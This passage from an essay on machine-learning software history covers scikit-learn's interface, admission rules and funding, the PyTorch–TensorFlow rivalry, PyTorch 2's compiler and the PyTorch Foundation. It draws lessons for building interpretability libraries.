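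By 2013 astronomers had astroML, a package compatible with scikit-learn, and a company was selling wiseRF, a random forest that followed the same conventions. Others later wrote compatible packages for problems such as data in which one category is rare, as *srlearn* (2019) describes. In *Stepping up as probabl's CSO to supercharge scikit-learn and its ecosystem* (2026), Varoquaux writes that scikit-learn's interface "has become a standard".

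Buitinck and colleagues were describing their own work, and they credit part of the package's appeal to Python, which handled the file and text processing around a model better than specialised languages did. So the interface may not explain most of the adoption. But outside packages followed it when their developers were free to ignore it, which is good evidence that it was valuable. A company with a rival random forest had a reason to copy the conventions of scikit-learn, a free competitor, because scikit-learn users could then try the company's product by changing a couple of lines of code.

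The interface also excludes many methods, because it assumes that the user hands over a table and receives predictions. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit because it needs a simulator in which the model can act, and active learning doesn't fit because it needs a person to answer questions during training. By 2013 the developers had ruled out reinforcement learning for this reason.

### Getting in, and getting taken out

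Anyone may propose an algorithm, but most proposals are unlikely to be accepted. scikit-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a rule of thumb that a method should have been published for at least three years, have at least 200 citations, and be widely used. Its proposer must use research papers or existing implementations to show that it matters, and demonstrate that it is useful for common tasks. The method must also fit the interface and should outperform those already in the package in at least some areas. The maintainers will also consider a clear improvement to a widely used method, such as a faster way of computing it.

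At the time of version 0.15, scikit-learn asked for 1,000 citations. The number is lower now, but entry has not become easier. When someone proposed an evolutionary method for selecting features in 2023, Varoquaux (2023) replied on the mailing list that the bar was now even higher in practice, because the team was prioritizing work such as documentation and better support for data tables.

The maintainers are strict because they have to keep each algorithm they accept working for as long as anyone uses it, while its author may lose interest after a year. Each addition can also interact with everything already in the library. For similar reasons, they removed hidden Markov models, a method for sequences such as speech, and sent users to a separate package. They say the project would probably "collapse under its own weight" if they took on arbitrary problems of that kind.

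Code goes through slow review before it is accepted. Two core developers must approve each change, and under scikit-learn's contributor guide, tests should cover about 90% of new code. Reviewers also consider whether a feature is worth the work of maintaining it.

The developers also remove features gradually. When they rename a function, the old name keeps working for two releases but triggers a warning that gives the new name and the version in which the old one will be removed. They follow the same timetable for changes to default settings, which could otherwise alter a user's results without an error message.

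The policy sometimes fails. In September 2023 a removal caused trouble for eli5, a library that explains models' predictions. Adrin Jalali, a scikit-learn maintainer, said in the discussion that the team follows its policy "unless we forget" or unless the warning fails to appear. A user objected that the project's version numbers do not show which releases might break other people's code. Even a careful project can break an explanation tool that depends on it, and the tool then needs its own maintainer to fix it.

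This reliability means that users wait longer for new features. About 11 years ago the team declined to support graphics processors (GPUs), which speed up many calculations, because the extra software would have made scikit-learn harder to install and maintain. Since then an outside consortium has defined a common set of operations for array libraries, and scikit-learn has used it since 2023 to run some of its algorithms on GPUs. Lucy Liu explains on the scikit-learn blog (2026) that converting one algorithm generally takes several maintainers many months. On the same blog, Varoquaux calls the June 2026 release a consolidation. It improved how existing models handle missing values and weighted data, among many similar repairs. Such work would not make a research paper, but it benefits a company that runs the same model every night.

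### What maintainers think of their funders

Between November 2021 and April 2023, Osborne conducted 25 interviews with scikit-learn's maintainers, its company sponsors and French officials. He asked what each funder wanted and what the maintainers thought of the money.

Jalali said the government's grant secured the project for at least five years, which let the team plan recruitment. Other maintainers were glad of the recognition. But officials at first overlooked maintenance and asked the team to expand into deep learning to compete with PyTorch and TensorFlow. The team refused because its expertise lay elsewhere, and the officials accepted this. The officials also wanted new open-source tools that would not compete with French companies, although a free tool almost inevitably competes with somebody's paid one. The first instalment had still not arrived 17 months after the announcement,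 a delay that a project without other income might not have survived.

Company sponsorship let the project offer permanent contracts, which research grants had not allowed. Maintainers also valued the sponsors' feedback, because sponsors had customers and needed the software to work. Several features came out of conversations with them. But sponsors had their own agendas. Nvidia, which makes GPUs, funded a maintainer who worked on GPU support. Another sponsor asked for changes to the project's materials, which two maintainers rejected as free advertising. One company left the consortium after a disagreement.

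Donations from individuals came with the fewest conditions but paid for little. They helped with events and marketing and had funded one internship.

The maintainers protected themselves mainly by having several funders, so that they could lose one and keep working. They also limited the influence sponsors got for their fees. Sponsors sat on an advisory technical committee, which had no say over a decision if two-thirds of the maintainers' votes agreed. François Goupil, the community manager, told sponsors that the team valued their suggestions but could not promise to carry them out. He also welcomed the French government's demand that the team match its €32 million with money from companies and other European public bodies, because foreign volunteers might otherwise think France had bought the project.

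Osborne's interviews are better evidence of how funding can cause problems than of how much it helped scikit-learn. He studied one thriving project, could interview only three company representatives, and had no similar unfunded project to compare it with.

They also mostly predate Probabl, a start-up that now employs most of the maintainers with a known funder. Varoquaux explains its safeguards in *Promoting open source from Inria to Probabl*: outside investors, founders and employees, and public institutions vote as three separate groups, and Probabl will not reserve parts of scikit-learn for paying customers. It plans to earn money from services and from separate products for businesses. It had raised €18.5 million by October 2025, but its chief executive at the time, Yann Lechelle, said many investors had feared that sharing ownership with the state would be politically complicated, according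 to Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan's AI raises €13m seed* (2025). Nobody yet knows whether these safeguards would last through a bad year for the company.

### Why repairs are hard to pay for

Funders can announce a new feature, but the benefits of maintenance are hard to show because it mostly prevents problems, such as wrong results or broken installations. One French official told Osborne that the finance ministry had wanted a measurable return, and that open-source software was "a product that cannot be valued on the market". Winning approval took months, even for a package that millions of people used.

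The people who benefit also have little reason to pay. A company can use scikit-learn for free whether or not it contributes, and Varoquaux points out that the qualities that make the package good, such as independence and easy installation, rule out the usual ways of charging for software. The problem is worse for packages further down the dependency chain. Scikit-learn relies on OpenBLAS, which performs basic arithmetic on tables of numbers and is unknown to most of the people who depend on it. One maintainer told Osborne that only two people looked after it.

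Donated code does not solve this, because somebody has to review it. Employees of Google and Microsoft were among the most active contributors to scikit-learn, and Goupil said their contributions were useful but added to the work of people who were already overloaded. He would rather the companies paid for a maintainer. AI coding tools have reduced the work of writing a contribution far more than the work of reviewing it. "AI has made our job harder," Liu says in Information Age's *The Australians fighting AI slop in open source code*.

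The case for paying maintainers is therefore strongest once a tool has users. Volunteers and students can write a good first version, as Cournapeau did, but his project went dormant until Inria's researchers picked it up. Reviewing other people's changes and repairing old code year after year is harder to fit around another job. Funding a tool before anyone wants it is riskier, since even a well-maintained package can go unused.

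### Which interpretability methods would get in?

Strict admission did little harm to scikit-learn's users because the methods most of them wanted were already old. Random forests dated from 2001, and logistic regression was decades older. People needed correct, documented versions in one place. Deep learning moved too fast for a three-year rule. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and a library with that rule could not have added it until 2020.

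A few methods for explaining models have already met scikit-learn's admission criteria. One is permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a table and measures how much worse the predictions become. Another is the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. Both need only a trained model and a table of data. Linear probes hardly need a new feature, since a researcher can save a network's activations as a table and fit scikit-learn's logistic regression to them.

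LIME and SHAP, from 2016 and 2017, easily meet scikit-learn's requirements for age, citations and wide use. Activation patching would probably meet the age and citation requirements, because researchers were applying it to language models by 2020. It doesn't fit scikit-learn's interface, because the user has to supply matched prompts and choose where to intervene, but a library designed for language models could drop the interface requirement.

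Sparse autoencoders are a less clear case. The papers that made them popular for language models date from the autumn of 2023, so they are only just three years old, and many of the variants now in use are younger. Sparse autoencoders would also have to outperform existing methods at something, and researchers still disagree about when they beat simpler techniques such as probes.

Age and citations only measure a method's standing among researchers. Scikit-learn can rely on them partly because its users can also call `score` on data the model has never seen, and drop a well-known algorithm that does badly. Explanations have no agreed score like this. LIME and SHAP could pass the age and citation rule and still mislead a user about a particular model, with nothing in the output to reveal it.

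If an interpretability library adopted scikit-learn's admission rule today, it would contain mostly attribution methods and probes, and leave out much of what researchers now want to try. Scikit-learn accommodates newer methods through scikit-learn-contrib, a collection of compatible packages that must meet technical requirements but need no minimum number of citations. The most popular methods there can eventually move into the main package. An interpretability library could use a similar split. Patching, probing and sparse autoencoders all depend on recording activations correctly, so a small, strictly maintained core could handle the recording, and the methods could stay in separate packages until researchers agree on how to judge them.

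## PyTorch against TensorFlow, 2015 to 2019: a small team that listened to researchers

In November 2015 Google released its neural-network framework, TensorFlow, for free. When Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017, TensorFlow was the "presumptive winner", according to TWIML's *Thoughts on PyTorch and the Growing PyTorch Ecosystem*. By 2019, about twice as many papers at five leading conferences used PyTorch as TensorFlow, and PyTorch has stayed ahead since. Soumith Chintala, who led the project for almost eight years, puts its adoption in AI above 90% in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025). A Linux Foundation report quoted in PyTorch's *2024 year in review* puts its adoption for model training at 63%.

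PyTorch and TensorFlow did the same job at the same time. Both were free, both worked from Python, and each had a rich company behind it. These similarities leave fewer possible explanations for the outcome than in scikit-learn's case.

### From Lua to Python

PyTorch grew out of Torch7, a framework that three researchers wrote in about 2010. Its users programmed in Lua, a small scripting language, while C code did the heavy arithmetic. From late 2015, a group of contributors separated the C code from Lua so that other languages could use it. In *PyTorch's design origins* (2023), Chintala recalls that the contributors had agreed online that Torch needed a modern design, but not what that design should be.

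In early 2016 a student named Adam Paszke asked Chintala for an internship. Only about three people at Facebook's AI research laboratory worked on Torch, and Chintala asked Paszke to build its next version. Sam Gross, who was between projects, joined full-time, and a few others helped. They kept the C code and wrote the new design from scratch.

To train a network, a framework has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Chainer, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, did this by recording each operation as it ran and then working backwards through the record. So did torch-autograd, a Torch add-on modelled on the Python library autograd. Chintala names Chainer and torch-autograd as the main inspirations for PyTorch. The team spent over a month revising the design, according to a post in the forum thread *PyTorch Tutorial for Deep Learning Researchers*.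 At the last minute they added a set of simple functions because a Torch contributor had "pestered us to death" for them.

Some important members of the Torch community opposed the move to Python. PyTorch's developers promised on their forum, in *Roadmap for torch and pytorch*, that they would go on maintaining the Lua version, which used the same C libraries. They also gave Torch users a way to bring their trained models with them. A function called `load_lua` read a saved Torch model and rebuilt it in Python:

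```
from torch.utils.serialization import load_lua
model = load_lua('model.t7')
```

The rebuilt model used Torch's layers, which the developers had translated from Lua to Python. The translated functions "should exactly match Lua torch", according to PyTorch's *Legacy package*.

The loader had faults at first. In the forum thread *Convert/import Torch model to PyTorch*, a user reported that two of his image models loaded but would not run. Another user traced most of the trouble to mistakes in three of the translated files, posted corrections, and agreed to submit them to the project when asked. The loader also rejected models saved with GPU data, so users told each other how to convert them first. The developers removed the loader in version 1.0, more than a year and a half after PyTorch's release. It was useful only to people who already used Torch, so at most it brought in some of PyTorch's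 first users.

### One mistake in two frameworks

TensorFlow 1 used a static graph. A program first built a description of the whole computation, then passed it to a "session" to run. PyTorch uses eager execution, in which each line runs immediately, as in ordinary Python.

Cai (2018), in *Faster ML Development with TensorFlow*, a set of lecture slides by a Google engineer, shows the difference with a few lines of arithmetic. Take a similar network that contains a mistake. It has one input, one weight and one bias. It multiplies 3 by 5, adds the bias, and takes the logarithm of the result. The bias should be 15, but the programmer has typed −15. The sum is therefore zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. In TensorFlow 1:

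```
import tensorflow as tf

x = tf.constant(3.0)
weight = tf.constant(5.0)
bias = tf.constant(-15.0)    # should be 15.0
z = tf.add(tf.multiply(x, weight), bias)
print(z)                     # Tensor("Add:0", shape=(), dtype=float32)
out = tf.log(z)

sess = tf.Session()
print(sess.run(out))         # -inf
```

The first `print` shows only that `z` will be a single number, because the program has not calculated it yet. The infinity appears on the last line, when the session runs the whole graph. In PyTorch:

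```
import torch

x = torch.tensor(3.0)
weight = torch.tensor(5.0)
bias = torch.tensor(-15.0)   # should be 15.0
z = x * weight + bias
print(z)                     # tensor(0.)
out = torch.log(z)
print(out)                   # tensor(-inf)
```

Here the first `print` shows the zero before the program reaches the logarithm. In a network with hundreds of operations, the programmer can print any value or pause at any line with Python's own debugger. A TensorFlow 1 user could also fetch `z` from the session, but only by naming it in the request. Google built a special debugger, tfdbg, which could run a graph until a value became infinite or undefined.

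Crashes were also easier to trace in PyTorch. It typically stops at the faulty line of Python, whereas TensorFlow 1 often raised the error only when the session ran, sometimes with a trace through its internal C++ code, as Ba Alawi (2025) describes in *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning*. Loops were harder to write in TensorFlow 1 because the programmer had to put the condition and body in separate functions and pass both to a special operation. This was a burden for researchers whose networks changed shape with every sentence they processed.

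The value `z` is an activation, and interpretability researchers want to read activations in this way while a network runs. In *PyTorch*, the framework's main paper, Paszke, Gross and colleagues (2019) write that users can observe intermediate results "to understand how a model works". A hook, which is a Python function the researcher supplies, can also easily change an activation if Python is in control when the network computes it.

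### What Google gained from the graph

TensorFlow's developers knew that the graph made their framework harder to use. Rajat Monga, who led the team, explained the decision in a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Rajat Monga*. Google already had many models running in products on DistBelief, an internal system with a simpler kind of graph. When the team designed TensorFlow in 2014, they tried some approaches that had no graph and looked much simpler to use, but they did not see how they would deploy the resulting models. Monga thinks this is probably why they chose a graph.

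Because a finished TensorFlow graph is data rather than a Python program, engineers could save it and run it on a phone, on a server without Python, or on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. TensorFlow could also divide the graph among many machines and simplify it before running it. PyTorch offered little of this at first. In an early O'Reilly interview, *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch*, Chintala said that even Facebook's engineers converted PyTorch models to another framework, Caffe2, before putting them into products.

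The graph did not always make training faster. In *TensorFlow Eager*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues (2019) at Google reported that an eager version of TensorFlow trained ResNet-50, a common image network, as fast as the graph version on one GPU. Python only has to queue the operations for the GPU to carry out. When Paszke and colleagues timed ResNet-50 in PyTorch, the GPU's work took about three times as long as the queuing, so Python's slowness hardly mattered. The graph did bring large gains on TPUs and for models made up of many small operations.

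Paszke and colleagues also compared the training speed of six frameworks on up to six models each. PyTorch came within 17% of the fastest framework on every model, and its average speed was higher than TensorFlow's on all six. PyTorch's developers ran these tests themselves, but the result is plausible because the frameworks used the same Nvidia libraries for most of the computation.

### Serving only researchers

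Chintala explains the strategy in *Growing open-source from Torch to PyTorch* (2021), the outline of a talk to another open-source community. TensorFlow was rumoured to have 10 to 30 times as many developers, and it was "trying to be everything for everyone". The PyTorch team decided to serve only machine-learning researchers. They bet that researchers would keep inventing unusual networks and would need a flexible tool that was easy to debug. Chintala says that if the field had settled on ResNets for a decade, a library specialised for them would have been the better product.

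The PyTorch team also paid no attention to GitHub stars and did not respond to speed tests. Torch's developers had spent a lot of energy improving their results in other people's speed tests and feature tables, which compared Torch with its rivals, when users needed other things. When someone at a talk asked how fast PyTorch was, Chintala would answer that it was more flexible and probably within 10% of the alternatives.

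PyTorch's developers did count how often public code contained the line `import torch` and how often papers on the preprint server arXiv cited PyTorch, because both showed that somebody had used it. A year after the release, they reported 87,769 such lines of code on GitHub. They also found PyTorch in 87 of the papers submitted to ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and TensorFlow in 228. But these figures lagged by about six months, so the team could not use them to learn what users currently needed.

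Chintala read nearly everything users wrote, including bug reports, forum posts, chat messages, and comments on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. Almost all the core developers also spent a lot of time talking to users. Some changes can be traced to this feedback. Users wanted PyTorch to handle arrays as NumPy did, so the team added the NumPy features users missed most. The early tutorials were thin, so Sasank Chilamkurthy, a user at a medical AI company, rewrote them on his own initiative.

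The team did act on at least one speed test. In August 2017 the developers of DyNet, a rival framework, showed that it was much faster than PyTorch on small language models. The comparison was useful because it revealed a group of researchers whom PyTorch served badly. PyTorch's developers had not realised that anyone was training models that small. They spent months rewriting the internals and cut the overhead of each operation from more than 10 microseconds to as little as one.

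### Five hundred notifications a day

The early team tried to fix every problem that users reported. In *Decisions and Pivots* (2022), Chintala remembers discussing with two colleagues how to get the number of open reports from 150 back to zero.

Within about two years of the release, he was going through roughly 500 GitHub notifications and more than 50 forum posts a day. He worked 15-hour days, was constantly exhausted, and got little else done. His colleague Edward Yang took over. Yang first watched how the work was done, then built a process that did not depend on one person.

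Yang describes the result in *The PyTorch open source process* (2021). Each day a different Facebook developer sorts the new reports, labeling each by topic and flagging the urgent ones, but must not fix any bugs while doing so. The labels automatically notify the developers who follow each topic, so nobody has to read every report. The team meets weekly to discuss the urgent ones. Someone also finds reviewers for code from one-time contributors, and a separate rota deals with changes that break the main version. Yang writes that the team kept each duty to an hour or two and changed the person on duty daily so nobody would let a week's reports pile up.

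The rota let the team keep hearing from users after it had given up on answering everyone. Staffing the rota every day required enough paid developers. Chintala says he learned that a large project has to set priorities and that leaving some reports open is not cruel. Most interpretability libraries will never receive 500 notifications a day, but one maintainer working in spare hours could be unable to answer everyone at a much lower number.

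### The shift in conference papers

Horace He, a student at Cornell, counted the papers at major conferences that mentioned PyTorch or TensorFlow, and published the results in The Gradient in October 2019 as *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*. He left out papers that mentioned both, and papers by researchers at Google or Facebook, who might have had little choice of framework. CVPR covers computer vision, NAACL and ACL cover language, and ICLR and ICML cover machine learning in general.

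| Conference | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
| ACL | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |

In one year, PyTorch papers at the five conferences rose from 167 to 588, and PyTorch's share of the combined total grew from 38% to 67%. The number of TensorFlow papers hardly changed, going from 278 to 285, although the article describes researchers as abandoning TensorFlow "in droves". The counts would look the same whether many researchers switched and newcomers to TensorFlow took their place, or most of the new PyTorch papers came from people who started with PyTorch.

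He had spent that summer as an intern on the PyTorch team, though he collected the data independently. Other counts show the same trend. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* (2019) reports that mentions of PyTorch in arXiv papers grew by 194% between the first half of 2018 and the first half of 2019. The number of ICLR submissions that mentioned PyTorch rose from 87 for the 2018 conference to 296 for 2019.

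Companies had not yet followed researchers to PyTorch. TensorFlow was still slightly ahead in new job listings, with 1,541 to PyTorch's 1,437. It also gained 13,700 GitHub stars in the same period while PyTorch gained 7,200, so stars did not reflect the shift among researchers.

Google offered eager execution as an option in TensorFlow from early 2018 and made it the default in TensorFlow 2 in 2019. TensorFlow's guide says eager execution makes the framework easier to learn and models easier to debug, which PyTorch's supporters had been saying for two years. Monga said his team had considered the idea from the beginning and would have added it eventually, but that without PyTorch "it might have taken longer".

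Users of TensorFlow 2 could still get a graph by marking a Python function for conversion. TensorFlow would then run the function once and record its operations. This could change what a program did. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a function that adds random noise generated by NumPy. In eager mode, the function adds different noise on each call, but the converted version always adds the same noise, because the numbers from the first run are recorded in the graph. Users had to learn when the two modes behaved differently. PyTorch was adding a graph mode with similar problems, but researchers who did not need it could ignore it.

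### Why researchers moved

Most of what we know about PyTorch's strategy comes from Chintala, who was looking back on a success. Paszke and colleagues, also insiders, attribute PyTorch's success to a design that balances speed and ease of use. The organisers of NeurIPS (2019), which published their paper, noted that many of the paper's claims "are not convincingly tested". The best-supported explanations are those that TensorFlow's developers also accept, or that fit a comparison with another framework.

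Python helps explain why PyTorch outgrew Torch. Like PyTorch, Torch ran each operation immediately, and it had the same company and many of the same people behind it, but it required Lua. PyTorch also had a better way of calculating gradients, which training depends on, so the comparison is imperfect. Python cannot explain why researchers chose PyTorch over TensorFlow, which had a Python interface from the start.

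Corporate money can't explain PyTorch's success either, since Google was spending more. In *Decisions and Pivots*, Chintala calls the early team "very underfunded". As a class project, Paszke and three fellow undergraduates wrote the first version of PyTorch's software for training on several machines. The project got much more funding when Facebook merged PyTorch with Caffe2 in 2018, but Chintala says the production work that followed did little for researchers. Still, Facebook's salaries made the early work possible, since few volunteers could have spent 15 hours a day on their users' messages.

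The case for PyTorch's eager execution is stronger because Google's engineers made it too. Cai lists "harder to debug" among the drawbacks of graphs, and TensorFlow 2 adopted eager execution despite considerable difficulty. But Chainer had eager execution before PyTorch did and never became as popular, so the design was not enough by itself. It did give PyTorch a lead that TensorFlow could not erase by copying the design. Horace He argued in The Gradient that once most researchers used PyTorch, others would prefer it because their collaborators used it and because they could reuse more published code. Reusable code is useful regardless of a framework's reputation, so this argument does not depend on the idea that popularity attracts users by itself, which Shen and Sood's experiments with purchased stars did not support.

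TensorFlow's developers also made the mistake of repeatedly changing the recommended way to build a network. By 2019 they had gone through at least four. Monga acknowledged that TensorFlow had had several competing interfaces and that users kept asking which one to use. For TensorFlow 2 the team chose Keras, which had begun as an outside project, because people liked it. But the new version broke some older programs, which gave their owners a reason to consider PyTorch. Chintala attributes much of PyTorch's success in research to its original design and its strong emphasis on backward compatibility.

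How well each team listened to users is harder to assess, because both say they did. Monga said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that listening to the community had helped TensorFlow grow. But many of the users he listened to were companies that had been running the same models for three or four years and wanted nothing to break. He said that compatibility had "a huge cost", which he thought was justified, and that PyTorch's developers had been free to care only about research. The two teams probably differed less in how well they listened than in whose requests they could act on. PyTorch's developers could give researchers what they wanted without upsetting anyone else, at least until companies began to depend on PyTorch.

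Interpretability libraries also start with researchers as their main users, so this part of PyTorch's strategy is easy to copy, but it may not lead to as much use in companies. He predicted that graduates would take PyTorch into companies, where they could build products with it. Graduates can bring an interpretability library just as easily, but a company can build its products without one.

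## PyTorch since 2018: company money, production use and a neutral foundation

By early 2018 PyTorch had a large following among researchers, but critics called it a toy that was not ready for production (use in products that serve people around the clock). That May, Facebook announced that it would merge PyTorch with Caffe2, its framework for products. The merger gave PyTorch's small team more staff and steadier funding, and changed whose problems they worked on.

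### The bargain of 2018

Caffe2's mobile version ran on more than a billion devices, according to the project's *Caffe2 and PyTorch join forces* (2018). Facebook's *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production* describes converting PyTorch models to Caffe2 for use in products as manual, slow and error-prone. A single framework for research and production would make this conversion unnecessary.

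In *Decisions and Pivots on PyTorch*, Chintala (2022) writes that he decided to merge. He accepted a rule that only Facebook engineers could put changes into PyTorch's main code, knowing that it would cause friction with outsiders for several years. The rule had a technical cause. Yang explains that Facebook ran its own systems on the newest version of PyTorch and that a program kept the public code on GitHub identical to an internal copy. A Facebook employee therefore had to press the final button for every change, even one from a trusted outside maintainer. This arrangement saved Facebook from periodically having to update an outdated internal copy.

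Merging the two teams took from 2018 to 2020, and Chintala considers it more a social problem than a technical one. During those years the developers rebuilt PyTorch's fragile internals, made it run on phones, and gave chip makers a way to support it without changing its main code. They also fixed its terrible performance on ordinary processors (CPUs). Researchers had not noticed the problem, presumably because they mostly used GPUs, but companies ran many of their products on CPUs. Self-driving-car companies and mobile app makers began to use PyTorch, and Facebook moved its own products to it. A little over a year into that move, Facebook had more than 1,700 PyTorch models in production and was training 93% of its new models with PyTorch.

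Researchers joked that little had changed since version 0.4, released in 2018. The new money did pay for some things they used, such as better tools for training on many machines. But the merger mainly explains how a tool built for researchers came to be used in products.

### Why TorchScript asked too much

Eager execution makes a program easy to inspect, but it gives PyTorch only one operation at a time. Suppose a program takes the logarithm of a million numbers and then doubles the results. In eager mode, the GPU reads the numbers from memory, writes the logarithms back, and then reads them again to double them. A compiler that receives both operations together can combine them, so the GPU reads and writes each number only once. To do this, the compiler needs a graph of the computation, which PyTorch's users had been glad to avoid.

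In their plan for version 1.0, PyTorch's developers promised that existing code would keep working as it was. They made the compiler, which became known as TorchScript, an option. It had two ways of obtaining a graph. One was tracing, which ran the model on an example input and recorded the operations. Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PyTorch 2*, show how this can go wrong with a function like this one:

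```
def f(x):
    if len(torch.nonzero(x)) > 1:
        return x + 1
    return x - 1
```

The function adds 1 if the input contains more than one nonzero number, and otherwise subtracts 1. If a user traces it with the input [0, 0], the recording contains the subtraction but not the `if`, because the `if` is a Python statement rather than a PyTorch operation. Given [1, 1], the original function returns [2, 2], but the traced version returns [0, 0].

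The other way, scripting, translated the Python code itself and so preserved the `if`. But TorchScript supported only part of Python, and a single unsupported feature made the whole model unusable with TorchScript. Ansel and colleagues had heard of people spending weeks or months rewriting large models to work with it.

Rewriting a model for TorchScript brought users little benefit unless they needed to run it without Python. Chintala thinks more people would have rewritten their models if TorchScript had made them ten times faster. His team focused instead on exporting models to C++ for use in products, because the main complaint about PyTorch at the time was its lack of production support.

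### Compiling what it can

PyTorch 2, released in March 2023, took a different approach. A user adds one line to a function or model:

```
@torch.compile
def g(x):
    y = torch.log(x) * 2
    if y.sum() > 0:
        return y + 1
    return y - 1
```

Python turns every function into a list of simple instructions, called bytecode, before running it. When the program first calls `g`, a component named TorchDynamo intercepts the bytecode and works through it, collecting the PyTorch operations (the logarithm, the doubling and the sum) into a graph. TorchDynamo then reaches the `if`, whose outcome depends on a number the program has not yet calculated. It ends the graph there, which Ansel and colleagues call a graph break, and compiles what it has collected. Ordinary Python then evaluates the condition and chooses a branch. TorchDynamo treats the remaining code as a new function and starts collecting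 again.

TorchDynamo also saves checks, called guards, with each compiled piece. The guards test whether an input matches what the compiled code assumes about it, such as its data type. If a later input passes, PyTorch reuses the compiled code. Otherwise, it compiles a new version. A second component, TorchInductor, compiles each graph into fast code for a GPU or CPU.

Ansel and colleagues tested both systems on three collections of models. TorchBench has models from highly cited open-source projects, the Hugging Face collection has transformers, and TIMM has image models.

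| Collection | Models | TorchScript worked | TorchDynamo worked | TorchDynamo needed no graph break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchBench | 80 | 36 (45%) | 74 (93%) | 52 |
| Hugging Face | 46 | 0 (0%) | 46 (100%) | 41 |
| TIMM | 62 | 61 (98%) | 62 (100%) | 62 |

TorchScript failed on every Hugging Face model because the models return their results in a type of container that it did not support. It did well on TIMM because TIMM's maintainers used TorchScript and had adapted their models to it. TorchBench is therefore the fairest comparison. TorchDynamo had to break the graph at least ten times in 16 of the TorchBench models, but those models still ran.

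On an Nvidia A100 GPU, compiled models ran 2.27 times as fast as in eager mode on average, and trained 1.41 times as fast. TorchInductor also beat six other compilers on average when all of them received the same graphs. At standard precision, models in the TorchBench collection ran 2.73 times as fast, but Hugging Face's transformers, which are closest to the models that interpretability researchers study, ran only 1.47 times as fast. PyTorch's own developers ran these tests and left out the warm-up runs, when most of the compiling happens. A company that runs a model all day would hardly notice the compiling delay, but a researcher who changes the code every few minutes might lose more time to it than the compiler saves.

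PyTorch 2 is PyTorch's clearest example of a large improvement that did not break users' code. Users could leave out the new line and keep working as before, whereas Google had to break some older programs when it added eager execution to TensorFlow. Natalia Gimelshein, one of the engineers, says in Meta's *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025) that the team knew the design had to work with people's existing models.

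Compatibility took a lot of work, though. TorchDynamo followed four earlier attempts to capture graphs from PyTorch programs, and the paper on PyTorch 2 has 49 authors, most of them at Meta (Facebook until 2021). The old system also left a backlog. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports that contributors closed more than 3,000 open issues in a single month of 2026 as they worked through long-standing TorchScript problems. Some of those issues may have been closed without a fix because they no longer mattered.

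A small interpretability project would not have the resources for five attempts at a compiler, but its library could follow the same principle by handling the parts of a model it recognises and running the rest unchanged. The library would then be useful on the first day, and users would not have to rewrite their models for it, as they did for TorchScript.

### Giving PyTorch away

In September 2022 Meta announced that it was handing PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software developed jointly by many companies. The first governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta said in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* that it would keep investing in PyTorch, to which it had committed hundreds of engineers, and that the way they worked would not change.

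The board handles business matters, and the maintainers make the technical decisions. Under PyTorch's governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals, so that no company can "buy their way into" technical control. A company can still employ maintainers and pay them to work on what it needs.

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, examined whether outsiders contributed more to PyTorch after Meta gave up formal control. Anyone could already use and modify PyTorch, so the transfer changed who governed it but not who could use it. This is unusual, because companies often open up a technology and give up control of it at the same time.

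Yue and Nagle collected the records of 4,138 people who changed PyTorch's code between April 2020 and September 2023. Of these, 1,402 worked for Meta, 569 worked for other companies, and the rest belonged to universities or had no known employer. For each month, they recorded whether each person had contributed. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition because Meta was already discussing the plan privately with some future board members.

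A simple comparison of the months before and after would credit the transfer with everything else that happened at the time. Yue and Nagle therefore subtracted the change in a comparison group:

effect = (change among outside companies) − (change among people without a company)

The share of contributors from outside companies who were active in an average month rose from 11.2% before the transition to 15.0% afterwards, an increase of 3.9 percentage points using unrounded figures. Among people without a company, the share rose by 0.8 points, and subtracting that leaves an effect of 3.1 points. Yue and Nagle describe the outside companies' rise as 25.7%, but they divide it by the later level. Dividing by the earlier level, as is usual, gives about 35%.

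The effect was about the same size during and after the transition, but it was statistically significant only during the transition because the later data were noisier. Activity at Meta jumped during the transition, then fell sharply to around or slightly below its earlier level. Several experienced Meta contributors made their last change shortly before the announcement. Outsiders contributed more and Meta contributed less, so the project as a whole gained little or nothing.

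The clearest increase in activity was among employees of chip makers. The share active in an average month roughly doubled, from 9.9% to 20.2%. (Yue and Nagle give the increase as 47.1%, which is much lower than their own estimates imply.) Among employees of cloud providers and companies that build applications with PyTorch, the share fell from 12.0% to 10.7%, but the change was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individuals.

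ChatGPT appeared two months after the transfer and might have prompted every chip maker to improve its AI software. To test this, Yue and Nagle also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Chip makers' contributions to TensorFlow did not rise in the same way relative to those of other companies, so a general rush into AI is an unlikely explanation.

### Why chip makers cared who was in charge

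Yue and Nagle explain the pattern with the economic theory of hold-up. If a company invests in something useful only within one relationship, the other party can change the terms in its own favor once the money is spent. A company that expects this will invest less.

Sharing control of PyTorch among several companies should reassure a chip maker more than an app developer. A chip maker might pay engineers for a year to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and their code would be of little use anywhere else. If Meta alone controlled PyTorch, it could later drop support for those chips or change the internals on which the code relies. A company that builds a translation app with PyTorch faces less risk because it needs only the public commands, which are unlikely to change much, and the licence lets it keep using the software whatever Meta decides.

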